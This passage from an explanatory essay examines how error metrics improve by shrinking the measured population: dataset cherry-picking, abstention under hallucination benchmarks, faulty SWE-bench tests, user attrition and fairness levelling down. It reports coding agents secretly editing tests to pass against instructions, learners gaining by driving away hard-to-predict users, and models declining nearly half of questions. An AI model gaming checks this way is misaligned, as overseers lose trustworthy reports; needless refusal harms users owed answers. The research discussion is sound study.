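| B | 6 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| C | 15 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

Method A has the lowest average error over all four datasets. B has the lowest on the first two alone, at 7, and C has the lowest on the last two, at 8. Each method's inventor could therefore publish an accurate table in which that method ranks first, by choosing which datasets to include.

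In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) examined the extent of this using 13 forecasting methods, from simple statistical rules to recent neural networks. They ran the methods on a varied collection of standard datasets, then looked at every way of choosing a small number of those datasets. Published studies in the field typically use three to six.

With four datasets chosen to favor a given method, six of the 13 methods (46%) could rank first and ten (77%) could rank in the top three. With three datasets, seven could rank first and 12 in the top three. With six datasets, ten could still rank in the top three. Going from three datasets to six reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

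Methods with uneven results benefit most from this kind of selection. Informer and TCN, two neural networks, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, and a researcher could make either look best by choosing the right five datasets. ETS, an older statistical method, had one of the two best median ranks and varied much less. An erratic method therefore makes it easier to produce an impressive table, even though most users need a steady one.

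Roque and colleagues show what selecting datasets could achieve, but they don't measure how often researchers do it deliberately. Their definition of cherry-picking includes choosing a few unrepresentative datasets at random. Still, there are more than 700 possible sets of four datasets, so a reader who sees a method win on four learns rather little unless someone other than the researchers chose them.

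### Declining to answer

A language model can also affect its error rate by declining to answer some questions. Researchers call this abstention and usually want more of it, because the alternative is often hallucination, a confident wrong answer. But if the error rate covers only the questions the model attempts, the model also chooses the population on which it is measured.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use a different definition. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and their benchmark consists of difficult factual questions. Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones, and a the number of questions that the model declines. Then

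hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

Artificial Analysis keeps this definition in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, so the population is every question that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. The benchmark also has a net score, 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), which adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and gives nothing for declining.

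Declining a question lowers the hallucination rate whether or not the model would have got it right. If the model would have got it wrong, i falls by one and the denominator stays the same, and if it would have got it right, i stays the same and the denominator rises by one. The table starts with a model that is asked 100 questions and gives no partially correct answers.

| Change from the starting point | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
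|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 10 |
| Declines 10 that it got wrong | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% | 20 |
| Declines 10 that it got right | 30 | 30 | 40 | 43% | 0 |
| Learns 10 that it declined | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 20 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

In the fourth row, the model knows more and makes no additional mistakes, yet its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 60% because the questions it now gets right leave the population. The net score moves in the sensible direction in the first four rows. Its weakness is that a model that never answers scores 0, as the last row shows. Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. It would be far from the top now, since the leading model scores 54.

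Small models have come close to the last row. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It declines the vast majority of the questions. Its net score was −1, while similar-sized models that guessed scored between −70 and −89. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) calls abstaining "the more honest posture".

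That seems right, because the benchmark's instructions are to answer only when confident, and a model with very little factual knowledge should decline very often. However, someone who sorted the leaderboard by hallucination rate to find a reliable source of facts would have found a model that rarely provides any facts.

MiniCPM5-2B, its larger successor, shows how much the choice of population matters. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it attempts 29% of the questions, answers 8% correctly and has a net score of −12, which implies that it answers about 20% incorrectly. Those wrong answers are 22% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate, but about 70% of the questions it attempted, which is the relevant rate for a user who has received an answer.

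*KGHaluBench* (2026) uses a third definition of the error rate, dividing the hallucinated answers by all the questions. Two of the models it tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave sound answers to 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined to answer about 31% and Gemma under 3%. Their error rates under the three definitions are as follows.

| Errors as a share of | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
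|---|---|---|
| All questions | 30% | 59% |
| Questions without a sound answer | 49% | 96% |
| Questions attempted | 44% | 60% |

Llama does better on all three, but its advantage ranges from 16 to 47 percentage points. *KGHaluBench* also describes some models as too cautious. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined almost half of the questions, and the smaller GPT-oss-20B declined 56%. The paper recommends that models that decline at least tell the user where to find reliable information.

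Artificial Analysis deals with the problem partly by reporting several numbers. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% in the overall ranking of models, and 100% minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model scores best by answering the questions it can get right and declining the rest. A model that declined everything would get 5 points out of 100, all from the second part. A model that always gave a definite answer would have a hallucination rate of 100%, so it would need an accuracy above 50% to beat the model that declined everything.

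A falling hallucination rate is good evidence of improvement when accuracy does not fall with it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. If the model had declined questions it could have answered, both its hallucination rate and its accuracy would have been lower.

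### Tests that ought to go

Some failing tests are wrong, and removing them makes a score more accurate. The original SWE-bench took problems from the history of 12 open-source projects and reused the tests that programmers had written at the time, some of which rejected correct solutions. To address this, in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

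OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained. The company examined the 138 of the 500 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One problem, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

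That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500, or 80%, and fails all of the faulty ones. If OpenAI deleted the faulty problems, the model's score would rise to 400 out of 418, or 95.7%. The deletion would be justified, but it would raise the score in the same way as an agent deleting tests it could not pass.

OpenAI examined problems that a model often failed, which biased its search toward tests that are too strict, because models pass the problems whose tests are too lax. Deleting only the faulty problems found this way would tend to raise scores. OpenAI instead stopped reporting results on the benchmark, partly because models had also seen some of the solutions in training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

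OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws OpenAI's earlier recommendation of it. This audit also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers identified this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, more than twice the share the automated review had found. Removing those tasks would lower the scores of models that had passed them with incomplete solutions.

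A benchmark's owner can also remove questions for being too easy. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it dropped questions that models had largely mastered, and most models' net scores fell. Artificial Analysis notes that the models had not become worse. Comparing old and new scores would be misleading because the set of questions changed.

Zhong and colleagues also had to discard faulty items, and their rule did not depend on how any agent performed. They ran each altered SWE-bench task with the original human solution and again with no solution. If either passed, the task was not impossible, and they removed it. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones before they measured cheating rates.

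The researchers told the agents in their benchmark to report faulty tests and leave them alone. Every test the researchers altered was wrong, so an agent that changed one back was, in a sense, correcting an error, and a programmer would probably want that error fixed. This defense has some force, but the agent still broke its instructions, and when an agent edits a test without saying so, its user can't tell whether it was correcting the test or making an excuse for its own failure.

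Zhong and colleagues therefore tried giving agents a way to stop work and ask for a human when they found an error in a task. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss of performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

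## Learning systems that lose the users they serve worst

Schools, surgeons and coding agents removed their own weak cases, but the users an AI system serves badly can leave on their own. If a speech recogniser keeps mistranscribing people with a rare accent, some of them will stop using it. The recogniser's average error then falls, although it recognises speech no better than before.

The population here consists of groups of users. Worst-group error is a model's error rate on the group where it performs worst. Researchers have developed several training methods to reduce it, and these work well as long as every group stays in the data.

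### Training for the worst-served group

A model normally learns by reducing its average error over the training examples, so a small group has little influence on it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues demonstrated this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), using photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, most of which showed waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. A standard image model classified 97.3% of the test photographs correctly, but only 60.0% of those in its worst group.

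Their alternative, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), looks for the model θ that minimises the largest group loss:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L(θ, g)

L(θ, g) is the model's average loss on group g, and loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The training algorithm gives each group a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

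1. Draw an example from one of the groups and calculate the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(c × loss), where c is a fixed step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups each start with a weight of 0.5, c is 1, and the loss is always 0.05 in one group and 0.30 in the other. After one example from each, the weights are 0.44 and 0.56. After ten from each, they are 0.08 and 0.92. In real training, the model also gets better at the second group, so the weights move more slowly and settle once the losses are equal. An earlier algorithm trained only on whichever group was currently worst, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

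Group DRO at first did little better than ordinary training, because a large neural network can fit every training example almost perfectly. This brings the loss close to zero even for the worst group, leaving almost nothing to minimise. The method worked once the researchers stopped the networks from fitting the training data so closely, by penalising large parameters or ending training early. The table gives test accuracy after tuning. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the model has to identify blond hair, and MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which it has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

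| Dataset | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

The worst group gained between 11 and 41 points, and the average fell by at most 3.5. These gains are real improvements in the model, because photographs of waterbirds on land stay in the dataset even when the model misclassifies them.

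### Training for the least satisfied users

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model typically relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise wins and losses into one score per answer. If people disagree, that score averages over their disagreements.

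*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how well a single reward model can serve a group of users. Compared with a language model trained for that group alone, the group's loss is at least C × d × (1 − s), where s is its share of the feedback, d measures how much more its preferences stand out than any other group's, and C depends on the set-up. The paper calls this an impossibility result, which seems a strong name for a lower bound that could be small. With C and d fixed, the bound also only doubles as a group shrinks from half of the users to almost none.

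Their experiments show a much steeper decline. They trained a single reward model on the preferences of two simulated groups in different proportions. The last column is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by each group's size in training.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
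| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the groups are split 10 to 1, the reward model is only 42% accurate for minority users, which is worse than guessing, so it more often favours the answer they would reject. Yet a developer who looked only at the average would think it served users slightly better than the model trained on equal groups.

Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts people into groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. In the experiments, it placed everyone correctly within four rounds. The second stage applies maximin. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

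Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on three pairs of groups, measuring how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's. With a single reward model and a 10-to-1 majority, the minority's win rate was 45–46%. With MaxMin-RLHF it was 56–60%, and the majority did no worse. However, the two groups were the same size when MaxMin-RLHF sorted them, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward model trained on equal groups. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over that model is 2 to 8 points for the same users. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both played the users and judged the answers.

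### When badly served users leave

Suppose a service has 900 users for whom it makes errors 5% of the time, and 100 for whom it makes errors 30% of the time. In each round, each group loses a share of its members equal to its error rate. Nobody joins, and the model never changes.

| Round | Large group | Small group | Average error | Worst-group error | Worst-group error, ignoring groups under 30 |
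|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 7.5% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 855 | 70 | 6.9% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 812 | 49 | 6.4% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 733 | 24 | 5.8% | 30% | 5% |
| 10 | 539 | 3 | 5.1% | 30% | 5% |
| 15 | 417 | 0 | 5.0% | 5% | 5% |

The average error falls from 7.5% to 6.9% in the first round. If everyone had stayed, the model would have had to cut the small group's error from 30% to 24% to reach the same average. But if each user makes one request per round, the number of correct answers falls from 925 to 861.

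Worst-group error is more robust at first, because it stays at 30% while the small group loses most of its members. It then drops to 5% when the last one leaves. If the developer ignores groups of fewer than 30, as Texas did when it rated schools, the drop comes in round 4, when 24 users in the group still get errors 30% of the time.

*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the model stays fixed and better-served groups grow relative to the others, average accuracy can only rise, and in the long run only the best-served group remains. The paper attributes the rise to the population becoming easier to predict.

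Even perfect retraining on the model's current users provably leaves only one group in every stable outcome. Several groups can coexist at a balance point, but it is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger, retraining fits the model more closely to that group, which then grows further. Which group survives can depend on the starting mix.

The surviving group may also end up worse off. In one of Saig and Rosenfeld's experiments, the two groups were ordinary photographs and their mirror images. A model trained on an equal mix was 93.5% accurate, compared with 92.6% for a model trained on either group alone, yet the simulated population drifted towards a single group. Saig and Rosenfeld could stabilise the mix by reversing the imbalance in training. If the users were split 60/40 and the target was 50/50, they would weight the examples as if the split were 40/60.

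Imperfect training sometimes stabilises a mixed population without any such correction. When they trained a network on handwritten digits with some wrong labels, for example, two groups could coexist stably. They also point out that all the remaining groups receive equal accuracy once the process settles, so a service that is equally accurate for all its current groups of users may have become so by losing the others.

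Real services also gain users. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models a group's size in the next round as its current size times its retention rate, plus newcomers. In the example above, 45 newcomers per round in the large group and 30 in the small one would replace those who leave. Even if each group gained 45, the small group would settle at 150 members and the large one would stay at 900.

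When the model also retrains, small differences can grow. Suppose that half of a service's users want a setting of −1 and half want +1, and the model picks the setting with the smallest average distance from what users want. With equal groups, every setting from −1 to +1 is equally good, so the model might pick 0. With one extra user at −1, the best setting is exactly −1, and moving there from 0 doubles the other group's distance from 1 to 2. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a less extreme case, in which a classifier was about equally accurate at first for two groups of equal size. In most runs, its accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

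The remedy that Hashimoto and colleagues propose requires a minimum share of users for the smallest group, but not data on who belongs to which group. It trains the model to minimize its loss under the worst reweighting of the data that this minimum allows. In effect, it ignores examples with a loss below some threshold and gives extra weight to the largest losses above it. This caps the loss of every group with at least the minimum share. If the cap is low enough in every round, no group's share falls below the minimum, so the method protects membership as well as accuracy. They concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice. In the simulation, their method kept accuracy at about 80%.

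The researchers also tested their method on text autocompletion. Paid online workers retyped tweets in either African-American or Standard-American English with the help of one of ten systems, then reported whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate how the user base would change over time. In the simulation, their method raised retention in the minority group from 0.70 to 0.85 and lowered it only slightly in the other group. However, the workers only reported what they would do, and the researchers had assigned them a dialect at random.

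### Learners that gain by changing their users

In these models, the loss of users is a side effect of training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ask when a learning system will exploit this kind of side effect. A news recommender built to predict clicks can become more accurate by learning to predict them better or by ending up with users whose clicks are easier to predict. They regard the second as cheating because the system changes the task instead of solving it.

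Training a recommender only on its immediate errors does little to reward driving users away, because the benefit arrives later. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden" and show that an apparently harmless change to training can reveal it. They studied population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner scores higher once its difficult users have left, so the algorithm copies it. This happens even though the goal is still accuracy, and it doesn't require any learner to plan.

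They tested this with a game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate. Simple learners almost never cooperated without population-based training but often did with it, especially when there were many learners.

With population-based training, the recommender in a simulated news service became accurate sooner and changed its user base faster. The simulation usually ended with only one type of user. Recommenders trained this way had changed their user base more than equally accurate ones trained without it, but only once accuracy passed 60%. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from changes it had made earlier. This worked well in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

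In the simulation, recommendations affect who stays by design. It therefore shows that a training method can speed up the loss of users, but not how often real recommenders lose users this way.

### Evidence from a working service

In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used data on about 410 million interactions between users and items on a commercial music service. They classed users as "popular-heavy" or "niche-heavy" if at least 70% of their activity involved items of that type, and counted anyone inactive for 30 days in a row as having left. Close to half of the niche-heavy users left, compared with a quarter of the popular-heavy ones. At those rates, a niche-heavy group that made up 10% of the two groups combined would fall to 6.9%.

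This difference is a correlation observed in a deployed system, so it doesn't establish that poor recommendations drove people away. Users who left tended to click on items further down their recommendation lists, which fits that explanation, but people with unusual tastes may also try more services. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) warns that a change in a population is rarely due to the model alone, since seasons, markets and policies change it too.

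In all of these studies, the full feedback loop, in which departures change the model and the changed model drives out more users, appears only in proofs and simulations. Shashidhar and colleagues fitted their own model of the loop to the music data, and it predicted that the niche group would eventually disappear, but they did not observe this. In their model, the favoured group drives out the other once its share of users passes a threshold. In one simulation the threshold was only 35%, so when the two groups were equally large, the favoured one drove out the other.

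A developer who studies only the remaining users may not notice the problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses predictions that influence both an app's existing users and its potential ones. In the worst case, the existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks most reliable on the data the developer has.

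### Outliers or a minority

Hashimoto and colleagues noted that mislabelled examples can look just like a minority group, because both have high losses. They left open whether a method could resist labelling errors and still protect the minority.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) partly addresses this problem by dropping the highest-loss examples from each batch and training on the remaining examples with the highest loss. Because it chooses which examples to drop separately for each batch, a dropped example can return later if the model gets better at it.

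Zhai and colleagues first showed that outliers can make worst-case training unstable and less accurate. On data about whether defendants reoffend, it was erratic and less accurate than ordinary training. After they removed the 1,000 examples that were hardest to fit, out of 5,049, it became accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, both problems returned. It seems unlikely, though, that all 1,000 removed examples were errors, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove good data.

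On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% with ordinary training, 66.4% with worst-case training, and 72.2% with worst-case training and trimming. Trimming also made worst-group accuracy fluctuate less during training. These gains are real because the test set still included every group.

Trimming 0.5% of the data worked best. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the photographs, so the trimmed examples could have included more than half of that group. Worst-group accuracy fell when the researchers trimmed more. They suspect that about 0.5% of the data is noise, in which case larger trims would remove good examples. Larger trims might also have removed much of a small group, but accuracy figures alone don't show which examples were removed.

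If each of the service's 1,000 users makes one request, the model makes 75 errors, 30 of them for the small group. If the developer trimmed some of those errors at random, a member of the small group would be six times as likely to be discarded as a member of the large one. The developer would see the damage only by testing the model on each group separately. Zhai and colleagues did this and used group labels to choose their final models. They report that choosing a model without such labels is very hard.

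The method also has technical weaknesses. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that nobody has proved that the method's algorithm converges, and that its filtering can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

### Who defines the groups

A developer can also lower worst-group error by redefining the groups. Treating the 900 users and the 100 as one group reduces worst-group error from 30% to 7.5%. Merging groups never raises this figure and splitting them never lowers it, because at least one part of any group has an error rate at least as high as the whole group's.

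*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A model approves every Black man and every white woman, but no Black women or white men. It approves half of each race and half of each sex, so a check by race or by sex alone shows no difference in approval rates. Similarly, a model that is wrong about every Black woman and every white man, and right about everyone else, has a worst-group error of 50% when people are grouped by race or by sex alone, and 100% when they are grouped by both.

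Checking every possible group would fail any model that makes mistakes, because the people it gets wrong are themselves a group with an error rate of 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore check only groups that a reasonably simple rule can pick out from characteristics such as race and sex. There can still be many of these, since ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 combinations. They prove that finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary machine-learning methods often manage it in practice. Their training method is a game in which an "auditor" repeatedly looks for the group with the largest violation and a "learner" adjusts the model in response.

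According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up found that standard fairness methods often met their targets for each characteristic separately but missed them substantially for combinations of characteristics.

MaxMin-RLHF finds its groups in the data, but the developer decides how many. If the developer chooses two and the users fall into three, the method merges the third group into one of the others and no longer counts its satisfaction separately.

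The group that is harmed may also be defined by something other than race or sex. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) tested what happened when a model for flagging patients began to use laboratory results, which only some patients had. When the model flagged the top 20% of patients, its catch rate among admitted patients without results fell by 72% to 80% in all five racial groups, while the rate among those with results rose in every group. A comparison of racial groups could easily miss this, because each group included both patients who were helped and patients who were harmed.

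The alert list was based on rank, so a patient could lose an alert even if their own score did not change. When the researchers froze the original model and added only a term for laboratory results, patients without results kept their relative order, but those with results moved past them. The frozen model caught only 7.3% of the admitted patients without results. Changing the alert list closed the gap, which none of the fixes to the model had done.

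## Reaching equality or first place by making others worse

A developer who wants a model to serve two groups equally well can either improve it for the group it serves worse or make it worse for the other group. Similarly, a competitor in a ranking can either improve or hold a rival back.

Suppose Fay scores 6 and Gus scores 9. The table shows how several changes affect three objectives: the gap between their scores, the lower score, and Fay's place.

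| Scores (Fay, Gus) | Gap | Minimum | Fay's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 9), the start | 3 | 6 | Second |
| (6, 6) | 0 | 6 | Tied for first |
| (6, 5) | 1 | 5 | First |
| (9, 9) | 0 | 9 | Tied for first |
| (8, 13) | 5 | 8 | Second |

If Gus's score falls to 6, the gap closes and Gus loses the lead, but the minimum is still 6. Judged by the gap alone, this is as good as both scoring 9. Fay comes first outright only if Gus falls to 5, and even then Fay's score is no higher than before.

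Lowering Gus's score can never raise the minimum. The minimum stays the same if Gus still has at least 6 and falls if Gus has less. Lowering Gus's score also can't raise any other monotone objective, including the mean, the median and the total. The gap and Fay's rank are not monotone, because both can improve when Gus's score drops.

Maximin therefore never rewards levelling down, which means reducing a gap by making the better-off worse off while nobody gains. But it doesn't always penalize levelling down either. As Barrett defines the rule in *Is Maximin egalitarian?* (2018), it does not rank (6, 9) against (6, 6), because the worst-off person has 6 in both. Under a common fuller version, the two are equally just. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of (6, 9). Both rules also prefer (8, 13) to (6, 9), although the gap is wider. Barrett argues that no known proof derives maximin from balancing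 equality against efficiency, although many people describe it as strongly egalitarian.

### The levelling-down objection

Someone who values equality for its own sake has a reason to welcome (6, 6). In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit raises this as an objection to the people he calls telic egalitarians, who think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be in one way an improvement, however it is removed. Suppose half the population is blind. On the telic view, it would be in one way better if everyone else lost their sight too, even though this wouldn't help any blind person see, and many people find that absurd.

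Pluralist egalitarians can reply that equality is not the only thing that matters. They also value people being better off, so they can say that blinding the sighted would be terrible overall. Parfit compares three outcomes: everyone at 150, half at 199 and half at 200, or half at 101 and half at 200. Most pluralists would rank the second above the first, because everyone is much better off and the gap is tiny. They would rank the first above the third, because the third has an average only half a point higher and a gap of 99. Pluralists have no formula for harder cases and have to judge how much equality is worth in each.

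Parfit's objection is that a telic egalitarian has to see something good in everyone being blind, even if the bad far outweighs it. Pluralism explains why an egalitarian would not blind anyone, but the objection does not depend on egalitarians being willing to do so.

The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts this consequence in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. A columnist for the libertarian outlet Mises Wire quotes him as saying, "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." The columnist likens this to consoling a witness to an air crash by saying that at least there were no survivors.

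Temkin's defence is to attack a premise that he thinks gives the objection most of its force. He calls it the Slogan: an outcome can be worse than another in some way only if it is worse in some way for somebody. The same goes for "better". He offers two main counterexamples:

- A generation can have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. Children born now would have poorer lives than children born later, but they would be different people, who would not otherwise exist. Having them now harms nobody, and the parents gain. Most people still think it is the worse policy.
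- In one afterlife, saints fare better than mass murderers. In another, the murderers fare better than the saints, and nobody is worse off than in the first. Most people think something is wrong with the second.

If those outcomes can be worse without being worse for anyone, then an unequal outcome can be too. Temkin thinks undeserved inequality is bad because it is unfair, and *Illuminating Egalitarianism* (2014) gives the example of a child who gets one piece of candy, sees another child get two, and immediately protests. A defender of the Slogan could answer that injustice is always bad for its victims, but Temkin points out that an egalitarian could then say the same of inequality.

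These examples make the Slogan look too strong, but they don't show that equality is one of the exceptions. Someone can think it bad for murderers to flourish and still see nothing good in universal blindness, so the objection can hold without the premise that Temkin attacks.

Parfit also describes an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. How the recipient compares with others is irrelevant, so taking points from Gus is simply a loss. According to *Prioritarianism* (2014), the philosopher Ingmar Persson replies that levelling down looks good on this view too, because it removes the benefits that matter least and so raises the average moral value of those that remain. Suppose each point up to 6 counts in full and each point above 6 counts half. Fay and Gus start with 15 points worth 13.5, an average of 0.9 each. After Gus falls to 6,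 they have 12 points worth 12, an average of 1. Removing Ada raised the average mark of a class in the same way, and the answer here is similar. The total value has fallen, and it is hard to see why someone who holds the priority view should care about the average instead.

The remaining reply treats equality as a duty about how to treat people, which Parfit calls the deontic view. On this view, an unequal outcome is not bad in itself, but an institution may act unjustly by producing one. The worse-off can then have a claim to be raised to the level of others without having a claim that others be lowered to theirs. This avoids the objection completely, but the view does not cover inequalities that nobody produced. If a world has two halves that are unaware of each other, one at 100 and the other at 200, a deontic egalitarian cannot call it worse on grounds of equality than a world with everyone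 at 145, because nobody has wronged anyone. This limit matters less for a model, since a developer has built it and a hospital has chosen to use it.

### How fairness methods make predictions worse

Many statistical measures of fairness score a model by the gap between groups. Demographic parity requires the model to give positive decisions to the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires the same recall (the share of true cases the model finds) for each group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that such measures do not set how high the shared rate must be. A cancer-screening model satisfies equal opportunity whether its recall is 80% for every group or 10% for every group.

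Developers usually set the level by picking the most accurate model that is equal enough, and the harm arises from this choice. A classifier typically estimates each person's risk and flags everyone above some line, such as 50%. For a person near the line, flagging and not flagging are almost equally likely to be wrong, so changing the decision hardly affects accuracy. Changing decisions further from the line reduces accuracy more. The way to equalise recall with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to change decisions near the line in both groups, flagging more people in the worse-served group and fewer in the better-served one. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and others that this strategy is optimal when the model's estimated risks match the true frequencies.

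This worked case uses invented numbers and is modelled on their lung-cancer screening example. Groups A and B each contain 100 people who will develop cancer. The model misses 40 of them in A and 20 in B, so its error rates on true cases are 40% and 20%. In A, 25 people fall just below the screening cutoff, and 10 of them will develop cancer. Another 50 people fall below that group, and 10 of them will also develop cancer. In B, 16 people fall just above the cutoff, and 10 of them will develop cancer.

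| Decision | Missed in A | Missed in B | Total missed | Change in false alarms | Change in all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag the 25 in A | 30 | 20 | 50 | +15 | +5 |
| Flag the 25 in A, stop flagging the 16 in B | 30 | 30 | 60 | +9 | +9 |
| Flag the 25 and the 50 in A | 20 | 20 | 40 | +55 | +35 |

The last two rows both achieve equal error rates. Accuracy counts an unnecessary scan and a missed cancer as one error each, so a method that maximises accuracy chooses the third row, which adds 9 errors instead of 35. But compared with the second row, the third misses ten more people with cancer in group B without finding anyone extra in group A.

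Mittelstadt and colleagues tested whether standard software behaves this way by running example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They tried three fairness measures in Fairlearn and one method in AI Fairness 360. In each case, the software narrowed the gap by raising the rate for the worse-off group and lowering it for the better-off group.

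This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because somebody gained each time, and one group's loss may have been necessary for the other's gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that the usual reports don't contain enough information to tell. These reports often give only the gap between two groups' results, so a reader cannot even see which group lost. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a starker finding from a computer vision study by Zietlow and others, in which most of the fairness methods examined equalised recall by lowering average recall for every group. They suspect that the models had deteriorated, since none of the methods had used fresh data to measure error rates during training.

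### Minimum rates instead of equal rates

Their remedy is to replace equality with a floor, which they call a minimum rate constraint. Instead of requiring the same recall for A and B, the developer chooses a level m and requires

recall for group g ≥ m, for every group g.

The developer still looks for the most accurate model that meets that constraint. In the worked case, a floor of 70% means missing at most 30 people in each group. The second and third rows both meet it, but the second has fewer errors, so the developer has no reason to stop flagging anyone in B. With a floor of 80%, the developer would choose the fourth row. Harming the group that already does better doesn't help meet a floor, just as it doesn't help in worst-group training.

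Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this on census records used to predict who has a high income. The unconstrained model gave positive decisions to women much less often than to men. As they raised the floor, the rate for women climbed until it matched the rate for men, and then both rose together. Standard demographic parity instead lowered the rate for men. They measured these rates on the training data because fresh data would have made the curves noisier, so the results illustrate the mechanism better than they predict performance in use.

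A floor usually reduces accuracy more than parity does for the same reduction in the gap. People also have to choose its level. In the worked case, raising the floor from 70% to 80% finds ten more cancers in A and sends 40 healthy people for scans. Mittelstadt and colleagues think it is an advantage that people have to argue about that trade-off, because under a parity requirement the software can settle it by whatever is mathematically convenient.

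### When parity may be worth a loss

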